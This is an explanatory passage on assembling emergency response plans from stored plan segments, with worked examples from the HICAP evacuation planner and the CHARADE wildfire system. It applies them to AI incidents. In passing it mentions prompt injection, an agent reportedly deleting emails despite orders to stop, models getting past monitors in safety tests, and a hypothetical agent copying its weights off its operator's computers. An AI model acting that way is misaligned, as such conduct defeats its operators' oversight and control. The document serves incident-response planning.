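# Assembling response plans for novel AI incidents from stored plan segments

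## What a stored response plan is, and what makes an AI incident new

An emergency response plan sets out who takes command in a harmful event, what people do first, whom they call and what equipment they need. Fire services, hospitals, power stations and governments keep such plans. Their planners usually build new plans by taking pieces of older ones, such as a procedure for clearing a building or a way of running shelters, and adapting them to the new situation. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have built programs that do part of this work. These programs search a collection of old plans, pick out the parts that suit the situation, change what does not fit and join the parts together. Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now need response plans too, for failures they have little experience with. It is an open question how much pieces of existing plans can help in an incident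 that nobody has seen before.

### Standing plans and incident plans

Emergency managers write a standing plan before anything has happened and an incident plan when a disaster is on its way or has struck. *Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning* (Karagiannis and Synolakis, 2017) treats the two activities separately because their working conditions differ so much. People writing a standing plan have time to build up a response organisation. Incident planners work in a hurry, with poor information, and often because the disaster has already departed from the standing plan's assumptions.

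Countries organize their standing plans differently. Since 2003, Greek regulations have required each level of government to write a separate plan for each hazard. French authorities write one basic plan for all hazards and attach annexes for particular ones. The French layout looks better suited to reuse because the common part applies to both a flood and a chemical spill, though Karagiannis and Synolakis, who describe the two systems as background, do not rank them. Either kind of plan may also contain standard operating procedures, which are fixed steps for typical situations. A plan segment is a part of a plan that carries out one task and that planners can use apart from the original plan.

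Incident planning has four phases. Planners first collect information about the hazard and the affected area. They then work out what people need, compare that with the resources they have or can get, and set objectives. Next they draw up one or more courses of action, each with its tasks, the unit responsible, the place, the time and the equipment, and consider what could go wrong. Finally they submit the result to someone with the authority to approve, change or reject it. Each plan covers a limited period, and a new round of planning begins as soon as a decision-maker approves the current one. At a small fire, the whole plan may be a few spoken orders.

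Karagiannis and Synolakis watched this process in 50 disaster exercises in Greece, France and Malta between 2000 and 2015, and interviewed planners afterwards. Some of the worst problems came early, when planners struggled to get information from the field, keep a running estimate of the situation and judge how long resources would take to arrive. They also had difficulty drawing up courses of action and deciding under uncertainty. A store of old plans can help with drawing up courses of action, but not with finding out current conditions, such as which roads are flooded. The better plans allowed some flexibility for foreseeable developments or left decisions to people lower down. These were exercises that the two researchers helped design and run, so real disasters may well be harder in ways not listed here.

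### Making a new plan from old ones

Computer scientists call the reuse of past solutions case-based reasoning. In planning, a case is a record of a past problem and the plan used to address it, and a case library is the collection of cases that a planner or program searches. In a widely used 1994 survey, Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

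In *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox illustrate the steps with a traveller who once went from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to San Jose, California, by way of Boston's Logan airport and a flight to San Francisco. The traveller now wants to go to a hotel in San Francisco. No earlier trip matches, but retrieval, the step of searching the stored records, finds two that come close: the San Jose journey and one from San Francisco airport to the hotel.

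The next step is reuse. The traveller keeps the flight, drops the shuttle that went on to San Jose, takes the subway to Logan instead of a taxi because it is cheaper, and adds a stop at a bank machine because money is short. The taxi ride to the hotel comes from the second record. Changing an old plan in this way is called adaptation, and joining pieces of several plans is called merging.

Muñoz-Avila and Cox focus on adaptation and end the example there, but it can be extended to the remaining two steps, revising and retaining the plan. Taking the subway works only if trains are running at that hour. A condition that must be true before a step can work is called a precondition. If the traveller finds on the platform that no trains are running and takes a taxi after all, they have revised the plan. They retain the corrected trip by adding it to the library, with a note about early flights,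 for use next time.

Emergencies make the last two steps harder. Responders usually cannot test a plan first, so they revise it while carrying it out, and they retain nothing unless someone finds time to record what they did and whether it worked.

How much old cases matter depends on what else the planner knows. Muñoz-Avila and Cox point out that a program with complete rules about its subject could work out every plan from scratch, so old cases would only save it some searching. Where a program has no rules, cases are its only knowledge. Most planners of emergency responses fall in between, with general rules that have gaps and cases that fill some of them. Hierarchical task networks break each task into smaller ones until every one is a concrete action. Plans written this way suit the mixture of rules and cases because they are already divided into parts.

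### What counts as an AI incident

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet whose entries needed a name. "Incident" was chosen because "accidents" and "failures" left out intentional harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do not refer to events.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm, and it can arise in four ways:

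- Attack, where the AI system is the target. A common form is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the system will read so that it follows the attacker's instructions.
- Misuse, where the system works but a person turns it to a harmful end.
- Malfunction, where nobody intends harm and the system gets something wrong.
- Uninstructed action, where an AI agent, a system that can act by itself through tools such as email or a command line, does something significant that nobody told it to do.

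Recent entries in the database, listed in *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), include an example of each. A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden prompt injection aimed at an AI system named Galileu. Extortionists reportedly imitated the voice of a Washington man's daughter and demanded $13,000. A Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. An agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

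The newest category of AI incident is action that nobody instructed. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* proposed only two categories for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency that writes technical standards: attacks on AI, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. By October, NIST and two other agencies had defined the "control incident" as a separate category, in which an agent compromises its operator's limits through actions that neither the operator nor an attacker asked for (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). A case in which an agent obeys a prompt injection therefore counts as an attack.

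These categories still overlap. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter whenever a company's hosted model has rules against the request, because the user must get round a guardrail. Definitions also differ. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), written for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the United States intelligence agencies, requires that the system's own undesirable or unexpected behaviour cause the harm. Under that definition the theft of a model is hardly an AI incident, whereas Raunak and Cihon list it among the attacks.

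### How many there are

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its numbering had reached Incident 1697 by September 2026, according to its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

Such totals are a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that entries can be added long after the events and that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editor was researching. The 148 entries for May to July 2026 include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton had searched the local press there. McGregor adds that counts should be compared with how much a system is used, since robotaxis may crash more often in total while becoming safer per mile.

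The mix of causes is just as hard to determine. Brennen reports that In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. Among Atherton's 148 recent entries, the largest group is scams, impersonation and fraud, with 27. Cheap tools for faking voices and faces probably explain part of the difference, but the two collections were compiled too differently to show a trend.

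The biggest omission is the incidents that companies don't publish. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios in September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes these as models getting past monitors and guardrails, largely in internal safety tests, and repeats Axios's finding that most are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. They therefore can't be compared one for one with the database's entries, but they may be better raw material for a response library, since the staff who dealt with them know what they did. A public entry usually describes the harm and gives little detail about the response.

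Companies have a reason not to share accident records, since a record that would help others avoid an accident can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor gives this as the reason accidents are politically harder to collect than attacks. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, draws on aviation to suggest a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports and a channel for anonymous ones.

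### Why an ordinary software response does not quite fit

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually repeat the input, reproduce the failure, find the faulty line and check that a correction works. With an AI system, repeating the input may not reproduce the failure, because the same input can give different outputs. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 named this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary programs also have faults that are hard to reproduce, but engineers treat them as exceptions.

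The cause of an AI incident is often unknown, and may stay so for a while. Turri notes that investigators have trouble inferring causes from a system's visible behaviour, which depends closely on the data and setting in which the system runs. Brennen says that understanding a failure can take weeks, and so recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone puts it into use. Such a plan covers what to do with the system while the problem is still unknown. Without one, the easy choice is to turn everything off. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that operators who cannot see how far the damage reaches may suspend far more than they need to, which is harmful if a hospital or a bank depends on the system.

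The evidence is also unusual. An investigator wants the prompts the system received, its outputs, and a log of every action it took through its tools. The workshop's participants said that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may capture none of this. A stored segment for "find out what the system did" therefore has the precondition that someone turned on logging before the incident.

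Agents also make containment harder. Security teams know how to cut a compromised computer off from the network, but an agent may hold passwords and permissions for many services, so it may still be able to act through those services after the team isolates one machine. It may also act faster than people can respond.

All of this is the judgement of practitioners, more than 400 of whom attended the workshop. Nobody has measured how often the usual methods fail. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's conclusion that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". NIST still plans to update its general guide to incident response and keep it in use, which suggests that many of the old segments still apply.

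### Three degrees of novelty

Calling an incident "new" is therefore too coarse, because most of its tasks may be old. This reference uses its own classification, which distinguishes a new combination of known tasks, a known task under new conditions, and a task that nobody has done.

In a new combination, responders have done each task before, but never together. Atherton's list includes a case from May 2026 in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly let strangers take over well-known Instagram accounts. Taking a faulty tool offline is routine, and so is returning a hijacked account to its owner. But if the locked-out owners depend on that same bot to ask for help, taking it offline delays the return of their accounts, so the work lies in merging the two tasks.

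Responders need to adapt a stored segment when a familiar task arises under new conditions. For example, the segment for cutting off an intruder has the precondition that the intruder sits on a machine responders can isolate. An agent that holds credentials for several services does not meet this precondition, so the team must revoke the credentials as well as, or instead of, isolating a machine.

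When nobody has done a task before, responders have no stored plan to retrieve and have to improvise, reworking what they know in the time they have. Suppose an agent copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto computers outside its operator's control. The three United States agencies single out the copying of weights as a concern. Finding and shutting down those computers would resemble the work police and security firms already do against networks of hijacked machines, so that part is a known task under new conditions. But the team would probably find no stored plan for forecasting what the copies would do next.

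This example also shows a weakness in the sorting. "Deal with an escaped model" is unprecedented as a single task but mostly familiar once divided into smaller ones, so its novelty depends partly on how finely a library divides its plans. Novelty also depends on who has access to the records, since a company may have to improvise a task that a competitor completed last month and never wrote about.

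## HICAP: choosing plan segments for evacuations

Evacuating civilians from a foreign city in a crisis is a good test for a planning system that combines general rules with stored cases. In these missions, which the United States military calls noncombatant evacuation operations, troops land, briefly hold an embassy or similar site, and leave with the evacuees. American forces carried out at least ten in the decade before 1999, so military planners could draw on written doctrine and case studies. But the missions differed too much for anyone to reuse an old plan whole.

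In 1999 researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland built HICAP (Hierarchical Interactive Case-Based Architecture for Planning) to help officers plan evacuations. Other researchers had proposed several planning tools, but the military had adopted none. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (1999) concluded in *HICAP*, from doctrine, case studies and consultations with planning experts, that commanders would accept a tool only if it followed doctrine, left the user in control and offered "plan segments" from earlier operations when the situation called for them.

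### Doctrine as a network of tasks

Evacuation doctrine sets out the chain of command and the tasks a mission must complete, but leaves open much of how to do them in a particular city. The team encoded this doctrine as a hierarchical task network of more than 200 tasks and recorded which tasks must come before others. Near the top are large tasks such as preparing a staging base, landing a small forward command party, landing the main force, processing the evacuees and preparing a safe haven.

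Officers can delete, add or reassign any of these, and sometimes they have to. Under the doctrine, the forward party should arrive early enough to plan the main landing. In Operation Eastern Exit, the evacuation of the American embassy in Mogadishu in January 1991, the danger was so immediate that the forward party landed with the main force.

HICAP breaks a task down by applying a method. A method consists of a label, the task it applies to, a network of subtasks, and a list of preconditions. If the preconditions hold, the subtasks replace the task. The planner repeats this down to concrete actions, such as sending up an unmanned aircraft.

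Methods taken straight from doctrine have no preconditions, and HICAP applies them from the start. Many tasks can be done in several ways, and for these the library holds competing methods, called cases. Each case is a single plan segment, drawn from either an operating manual or a report on a past mission.

### Keeping track of who does what

HICAP also holds a chart of the units in the task force and links each task to the unit responsible for it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the need for these links with an episode from Eastern Exit. Doctrine requires troops to search evacuees before they board military transport. By their account, planners never assigned the search to any team on the ground, and one evacuee produced a weapon during the helicopter flight. The crew confiscated it at once. With HICAP, a planner could have seen that no unit had the search task.

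*Eastern Exit*, Siegel's (1991) detailed history of the operation, suggests a different cause. Siegel writes that the evacuee asked a crew member, on boarding, what to do with his automatic pistol. Nobody had searched any of the 61 people on the first flight out, mainly because the team meant to process evacuees was too small. Only two of its members came with the 60-strong landing force, because the plan was to bring more on a later flight if needed. The first evacuees left on the helicopters that had brought the landing force, and naval headquarters then cancelled the later flight.

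So the trouble looks more like a shortage of people, made worse by the schedule, than a forgotten task. A list of tasks and owners helps planners spot a forgotten task, but it reveals a shortage only if it also records how many people each task needs and when they will arrive. The first version of HICAP had no such check, but by the following year it had a module that alerts users to resource conflicts, according to *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000).

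### Choosing a segment by answering questions

When the planner selects a task to fill in, HICAP opens a dialogue. It lists the cases that could be used to carry out the task and the unanswered questions about the situation. HICAP puts the questions that occur most often among the leading cases at the top, so an early answer usually affects several cases. The planner can answer any of the questions, in any order, and each answer reorders both lists. The dialogue ends when the planner picks a case.

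For example, the standard procedure for selecting assembly areas is to gather all the evacuees in the embassy. One question on the screen is whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. If the planner answers "uncertain", the case for situations where this is unknown becomes the top-ranked one. Picking that case replaces the original task with two subtasks: send an unmanned aircraft to look, and determine whether hostile forces are there.

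When the user selects the subtask of determining whether hostile forces are present, HICAP opens a new dialogue. One option is that the aircraft detects hostile forces, which leads to a task of dealing with them. After the user answers one more question, HICAP retrieves a segment from Eastern Exit with two concrete steps: assign an escort strong enough to deter an attack, and escort the evacuees to the embassy.

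Siegel describes the convoys behind that segment. In one, nine Marines and SEALs joined embassy security staff in three hardened vehicles, drove to a compound a block and a half away, and returned within ten minutes with 22 people. They had orders not to stop at roadblocks and to shoot their way through if necessary. A later convoy fetched 39 Soviet citizens. The landing force was not allowed to leave the embassy for that one, so Somali police escorted it for a fee. The two-step segment omits these details, which makes it easier to reuse, but the next planner has to work out again how to handle roadblocks and who will escort the convoy.

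The stored case for "uncertain" may be the most useful idea in the example, because a planner can retrieve it when information is missing and its steps are for gathering that information. Brennen similarly advises having a containment plan ready for AI failures that nobody yet understands.

### How the program ranks the cases

HICAP stores the preconditions of each case as pairs of questions and answers. To rank a case, it counts the planner's answers that match, subtracts those that conflict, and divides by the number of pairs in the case:

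score = (matches − mismatches) ÷ number of question-answer pairs in the case

An unanswered question counts neither for nor against a case, so scores run from −1 to 1. The table below applies the formula to three cases for the assembly-area task. The three general approaches and the question about hostile forces come from HICAP, while the other questions and the stored answers are invented for illustration.

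| Case | Stored answers | Score if the planner has answered only "hostile forces: uncertain" | Score if the answers are "hostile forces: yes", "escorts available: no", "room in embassy: yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather everyone in the embassy (standard procedure) | Hostile forces: no. Room in embassy: yes. | (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5 | (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0 |
| Find out whether hostile forces are present | Hostile forces: uncertain. | (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1 | (0 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1 |
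| Evacuate from several sites (recorded episode) | Hostile forces: yes. Escorts available: no. Room in embassy: no. | (0 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.33 | (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

When the planner knows almost nothing, the stored case for gathering information ranks first by a wide margin. Once the planner knows more, the case for evacuating from several sites ranks first, even though one of its stored answers doesn't match the situation.

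The formula gives every question the same weight, so a conflict over floor space lowers a case's score as much as a conflict over whether anyone is shooting. It also favours short cases, because a case with one pair reaches the top score after one matching answer, while a case with five pairs needs five. A detailed record of a past mission therefore tends to rank below a sketchy one until the planner has answered many questions.

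An extreme form of this problem occurs when all the pairs of one case also appear in a longer case, because the shorter case then keeps the longer one from coming up. During library maintenance, HICAP alerts the user to such cases, and the user can revise or delete either case. Otherwise, the main protection against a bad ranking is that the planner chooses the case and can ignore the scores.

### Strict and partial matching

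Whether the planner may choose a case depends on whether it is a standard operating procedure or a recorded episode. A standard operating procedure becomes available only when the planner has answered all of its questions and every answer matches. In the table, gathering everyone in the embassy is ruled out as soon as the planner reports hostile forces, whatever its score. A recorded episode stays available even if some of its questions have no answer or have answers that don't match. People typically apply standard procedures rigidly, according to *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning* (Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues, 1999). The planner should use a procedure if one matches completely, and otherwise the most similar episode.

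Strict matching has some merit, because a drilled procedure is most useful under the conditions people drilled it for. Siegel attributes much of the speed of planning for Mogadishu to procedures the Marines had worked out in earlier training. But a library that allowed only strict matches would have nothing to offer in a situation that violated at least one assumption of every procedure. Partial matching lets HICAP suggest something for a situation that nobody has recorded exactly.

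The score does not distinguish harmless mismatches from ones that ruin the plan. An episode that fits in every respect except that it relied on helicopters is useless to a commander who has none. In *SiN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (2001) dealt with this by splitting the conditions of a case into preconditions, which must hold, and preferences, which affect only the ranking.

Two of the HICAP cases concern transport from a staging base to the evacuees. The helicopter case has one precondition, that helicopters are available, and one preference, fine weather. The ground case has one precondition, that ground vehicles are available, and two preferences, rain and no imminent danger to the evacuees.

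Suppose it is raining and the evacuees are in no immediate danger. Applying the 1999 formula to the preferences gives the helicopter case a score of −1 and the ground case a score of 1. If the evacuees are in danger, the ground case drops to 0 but still scores higher. If there are no ground vehicles, the ground case is left off the list whatever its score.

The same split between preconditions and preferences would suit a library for AI incidents. In a segment for investigating what an AI agent did, logging would stay a precondition, but the type of agent could be a preference.

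SiN also combines the question dialogue with SHOP, a rule-based planning program. When SHOP has a rule for a task, it breaks the task down itself. Otherwise, the user chooses among the cases. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that any plan SiN returns is one that SHOP could have produced from any complete set of rules consistent with the partial rules and the cases. The proof takes the cases as given, so it does not rule out segments that were mistaken or wrongly recorded.

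### The test with 64 evacuees

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested HICAP in 1999 on the decision of how to move 64 evacuees from a crossroads outside a city, through wooded country and past a government compound, to an embassy. The four options were to use eight armoured trucks or eight transport helicopters, each with or without an escort. The escort was eight tanks for the trucks or eight attack helicopters for the transports. Hostile two-person infantry teams waited in the same positions in both scenarios, carrying anti-tank missiles in one and anti-aircraft missiles in the other.

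The team tested the options in a Marine Corps version of ModSAF, a simulator the US Army had developed for training exercises. Chance affects each simulated battle, so they ran every option ten times in each scenario, for a total of 80 runs of about 15 minutes each. One researcher operated the simulator. Another used HICAP, starting with no knowledge of the hostile forces and learning about them only from the questions on the screen. This planner chose helicopters with an escort in the anti-tank scenario and trucks with an escort in the anti-aircraft scenario.

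The table gives average casualties per run over ten runs. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed, is in brackets where it is not zero. Evacuee casualties are individuals out of 64, and the other columns count military teams.

| Option | Evacuees: anti-tank | Evacuees: anti-aircraft | Friendly teams: anti-tank | Friendly teams: anti-aircraft | Hostile teams: anti-tank | Hostile teams: anti-aircraft |
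|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.4 (5.1) | 0 | 0.8 (0.6) | 0 | 5.5 (1.3) | 4.2 (0.8) |
| Trucks with tanks | 3.2 (10.1) | 0 | 7.4 (1.5) | 0 | 6.5 (1.8) | 7.6 (0.6) |
| Transport helicopters | 56.0 (9.2) | 64.0 | 7.0 (1.2) | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport and attack helicopters | 0 | 20.0 (18.6) | 0.8 (1.5) | 6.3 (4.4) | 8.0 | 5.7 (2.9) |

The team compared HICAP's choices with three simpler strategies. Random choice averages all four options, and "always escort" averages the two options with an escort. "Most frequent plan" uses trucks with tanks, the usual choice for this task in the evacuations of the previous decade. The casualty figures give the following averages.

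| Strategy | Evacuees: anti-tank | Evacuees: anti-aircraft | Friendly teams: anti-tank | Friendly teams: anti-aircraft | Hostile teams: anti-tank | Hostile teams: anti-aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HICAP | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Random choice | 16.4 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Always escort | 1.6 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Most frequent plan | 3.2 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

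No strategy beat HICAP in either scenario on the three measures, which the team took from the Navy's list (few evacuee casualties, few friendly casualties and many hostile ones). HICAP's advantage was much smaller over the most frequent plan than over random choice. In the anti-aircraft scenario, HICAP's user chose the most frequent plan, trucks with tanks, so the whole advantage over that strategy comes from the anti-tank scenario.

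There, evacuee casualties averaged 0 against 3.2 under the habitual plan, with a standard deviation of 10.1. Over ten runs, those figures are possible only if nine runs had no evacuee casualties and one had 32, half the group, so the advantage for evacuees rests on a single bad run. The advantage for friendly forces is well supported, at 0.8 teams lost against 7.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each. Most of the losses under the habitual plan must have been escorting tanks, since the evacuees' trucks mostly got through.

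The 80 runs also give more evidence about the four options than about HICAP, because HICAP's user made only two decisions. Someone choosing at random would have avoided all evacuee casualties in both scenarios one time in eight. HICAP's user could also look for information about the threat, while the three simpler strategies were fixed in advance. An officer who knew what missiles the enemy carried but had no case library might have made the same choices. The experiment did not include such an officer, so it cannot separate the value of asking questions from the value of stored segments.

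### From one choice to a whole plan

The experiment covered one choice of one segment. Assembling a whole plan is a different problem, because a segment that suits one task may interfere with another, for instance by using up the helicopters it needs. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Decision Making*, an April 1999 progress report, Nau and Munoz-Avila say the team had left several cases out of the library because it wanted a proof of concept first. The team had yet to add a component for keeping the whole plan consistent or run a large-scale test in the simulator.

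In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues later tested HICAP on whole plans, though with an evaluator they had built themselves and no military planners. The military had not yet scheduled the program for a training exercise, so the researchers wrote a simulated user that answered HICAP's questions and produced 18-step plans for 100 starting situations. They ran it once with and once without 11 lessons from the Navy's collection of past experience. One lesson was to take a third more medical supplies to a tropical climate.

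With the lessons, the average operation took 32 hours 48 minutes instead of 39 hours 50 minutes, and evacuee casualties fell from 11.5% to 8.7%. However, the team built both the evaluator and the program's knowledge from the available lessons, so plans that followed the lessons were likely to score well. The time saving was significant only under a lenient statistical test. Both sets of plans came from HICAP, so the comparison doesn't show whether assembling a plan from segments beats writing one by hand.

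The argument for building lessons into the program is more persuasive. Weber and colleagues interviewed officers, civilian employees and contractors, and had the impression that potential users considered most military collections of lessons useless. Someone planning an operation rarely has time to find the right collection, learn its search tool and interpret the results. HICAP shows a lesson when the planner reaches the task it concerns and the conditions are similar enough.

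Building such a library takes a lot of manual work. The Navy's collection held 5,120 lessons, about 56 of which concerned evacuations, and Aha and colleagues picked 11 that were relevant and clear enough to use. Each lesson then needed a target task and conditions that a program could compare with the situation. This work has remained an obstacle for planners of this kind, and *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval* (2025), a University of Stuttgart thesis, uses language models to reduce it.

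HICAP's users also do most of the work of adapting a segment, and can edit any task by hand. Programs from the same decade for fighting forest fires and responding to disasters gave more help with adaptation.

### Events nobody planned for

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues put unforeseen events during execution outside the scope of their work, but HICAP can help an officer prepare before a mission. The officer can change an answer, see which cases move up in the ranking, and build a second plan for, say, a unit that cannot do its job. Changing an answer does not change the existing plan, so the officer has to notice the new ranking and choose again. The contingency plans therefore cover only situations that the library's questions address and that the officer thinks to consider.

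Several times in one day, Eastern Exit ran into problems that neither kind of preparation covered. The helicopter pilots spent 15 to 20 minutes over a city at war looking for the embassy, partly because their map dated from 1969. During the final evacuation that night, according to Siegel, a Somali major came to the embassy gate, reportedly holding a grenade, and threatened to shoot the helicopters down if they took off. The ambassador, James Bishop, ordered the evacuation to continue and went to talk to him. Bishop gave the major several thousand dollars and the keys to some of the cars in the compound, and kept him talking all the way to the landing zone.

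## CHARADE and DIAL: adapting a retrieved plan to a fire or a flood

Two other programs of the 1990s did more than HICAP to adapt a stored plan for the user. CHARADE, a European system for forest fires, checked whether crews would have time to carry out an old plan before the fire reached them. DIAL, a program from Indiana University for floods, earthquakes and chemical spills, looked for substitutes when an old plan relied on people or organisations that the new place did not have.

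*Acquiring Case Adaptation Knowledge* (Leake, Kinley and Wilson, 1996) reports that experts agreed automatic adaptation of stored cases was not yet practical in working applications. Part of the difficulty is that a program normally needs rules to change a case, but people turn to stored cases in fields where nobody can write down reliable rules.

### CHARADE's inputs

CHARADE planned the first attack on a fire, meaning the crews and equipment a control centre sends before the fire grows large. Companies and research institutes from Italy, France and Spain developed it under a European research programme that ran from 1990 to 1994. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research projects, they interviewed firefighting organisations in all three countries. They then built a demonstrator for the operator of a typical Italian provincial control centre, with Sardinia as the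 main example.

CHARADE drew on a digital map of the terrain around the fire, a model of fire spread that forecast where the front would be, and a database of the resources the centre could send. It could take part of its description of the situation from the map and the model, whereas an officer using HICAP had to supply the facts by answering questions.

The program used that description to search for plans from similar fires. *Cases on Fire* (Ricci, Avesani and Perini, 1999) treats a retrieved plan as an assumption about what might work, which a second component then tests for feasibility. Retrieval can be fairly loose because that test may rule out a poor suggestion.

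The developers created the first cases by putting an expert into made-up situations and simulating the decisions. They meant to use these scenarios both to fill the library and to define the test cases. If the same scenarios served both purposes, the tests were probably too easy.

### A separate measure of distance for each case

To find similar fires, a program needs a way to measure how much two fires differ. Suppose the library holds a fire that a crew put out with hand tools in a wind of 20 km/h. The old plan should still work at a new fire where the wind is 10 km/h, but it may endanger the crew where the wind is 30 km/h. An ordinary distance measure rates both new fires as equally similar to the old one, since each differs from it by 10 km/h.

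CHARADE's measure was local, which means that each stored case had its own weights. It was also asymmetric: each feature of a case had two weights, one for new fires with a higher value and one for new fires with a lower value. In simplified form:

distance = square root of the sum, over all features, of (weight × difference)²

The program sets the weight by the direction of the difference, whereas HICAP's score gives every question the same weight in every case.

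An example with one feature and invented numbers shows how feedback changes the result. The library also holds a fire that engines stopped along a road in a wind of 45 km/h. At first all the weights are 0.05. For a new fire with a wind of 30 km/h, the distance is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the hand-tool case and 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 to the engine case, so the program retrieves the hand-tool case.

Because that was a bad choice, the learning procedure raises the weight that the hand-tool case uses for windier fires, which increases the case's distance from them. After several such corrections the weight might be 0.1. The distance is then 1.0, and the engine case ranks first. The weight for calmer fires has not changed, so the hand-tool case is still the nearest for a fire with a wind of 10 km/h. After a good choice, the procedure lowers the weight a little.

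On standard test data, the method kept fewer examples and was more accurate than common procedures for thinning out a library (Ricci and Avesani, 1999, *Data Compression and Local Metrics for Nearest Neighbor Classification*). That would be useful in a field with few records.

But every example in test data of this kind has a known right answer, whereas nobody learns how the other plans for a fire would have turned out. The measure also has many weights to learn. A library of 50 fires with ten features each has 1,000, and feedback on one retrieval affects only a few. Cases that the program seldom retrieves keep roughly their initial weights, and most cases in an emergency library are probably seldom retrieved.

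### Checking an old plan against the fire's arrival

Even a well-chosen plan may take too long. CHARADE therefore represented each action in a plan by its start and end times, and each requirement as a limit on the difference between two times. Suppose an old plan calls for a crew to cut a firebreak, a strip cleared of anything that burns. The fire-spread model predicts that the new fire will reach the chosen line 90 minutes after the alarm (the numbers here are again invented).

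| Requirement | Limit in minutes |
|---|---|
| The crew needs 10 minutes to assemble | departure − alarm ≥ 10 |
| The drive takes 35 minutes | arrival − departure ≥ 35 |
| Cutting the firebreak takes 50 minutes | finish − arrival ≥ 50 |
| The crew must finish 10 minutes before the fire comes | fire − finish ≥ 10 |
| The fire reaches the line within 90 minutes | fire − alarm ≤ 90 |

Adding the first four lines gives fire − alarm ≥ 105, which contradicts the last line. The plan is 15 minutes too slow, and no choice of starting times can fix that.

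The same reasoning works for plans with many actions, including simultaneous ones. The program can write a maximum gap between two moments as "later minus earlier is at most so much", and a minimum gap as "earlier minus later is at most" a negative number. It can then draw each requirement as an arrow between the two moments, labelled with its number. A schedule exists unless the numbers around some loop of arrows add up to less than zero. In the example, the loop from the alarm to the fire and back adds up to 90 − 10 − 50 − 35 − 10 = −15, so no schedule exists.

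The check also shows how the plan could be fixed. A crew only 15 minutes' drive away would need 85 minutes in all, leaving five to spare. The first crew could instead cut its firebreak further back, at a line the fire will not reach for 120 minutes, and have 15 minutes to spare if the drive there takes no longer. After the officer makes a change, the program checks the times again. Its developers also worked on algorithms that update the check after each change, because an officer may try several.

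A plan can pass such a check and still fail. If the officer enters the nearer crew's drive as "15 to 25 minutes", the check finds a schedule because a 15-minute drive fits. But the crew cannot control how long the drive takes, and if it takes 25 minutes, the plan takes 95 minutes, which is too long. A cautious planner should enter the longest plausible duration for each action and the earliest plausible arrival of the fire. The check also does not cover whether the firebreak is wide enough to stop the fire.

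Operators of AI systems could check their playbooks in the same way if they have a deadline to check against. Some deadlines are written down, such as those for reporting an incident to a regulator. But there is seldom anything like a fire-spread model for the harm itself, so a team might instead have to ask which of two containment plans takes less time.

### CARICA and the training of firefighters

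CHARADE ended as a demonstrator. Its retrieval method had worked on test data, but according to CORDIS, nobody had tested the system during a real fire, and potential users were not yet confident that it could handle large fires or run around the clock.

A follow-up project named CARICA was meant to close this gap. The French civil security's coordination centre for the south-east and its international training centre agreed to try an adapted version in shadow mode, running it alongside real operations while people made decisions without it. The developers planned to tune the program to French practice in time for the 1996 fire season and, if it did well, deploy it in the départements of southern France. The project record lists these aims but no results.

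The other half of CARICA was a database of real firefighting operations, with a tool that made it easy for firefighters to add more. Trainees could study it on their own, crews could use it to review a fire, and instructors could build exercises from it. Ricci and colleagues describe the software as a second application of case-based reasoning, for teachers and students. It showed which features of a fire tended to occur together, grouped similar operations and picked out typical examples.

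A case library does not need to be as good for teaching as for command, because students have time to read a case and can learn from one that fits their question badly. Firefighters who record operations for training also create cases that a planning program could use later, so a fire service that wants a library for emergencies may do better to start with one for training.

### When nobody can fill a role

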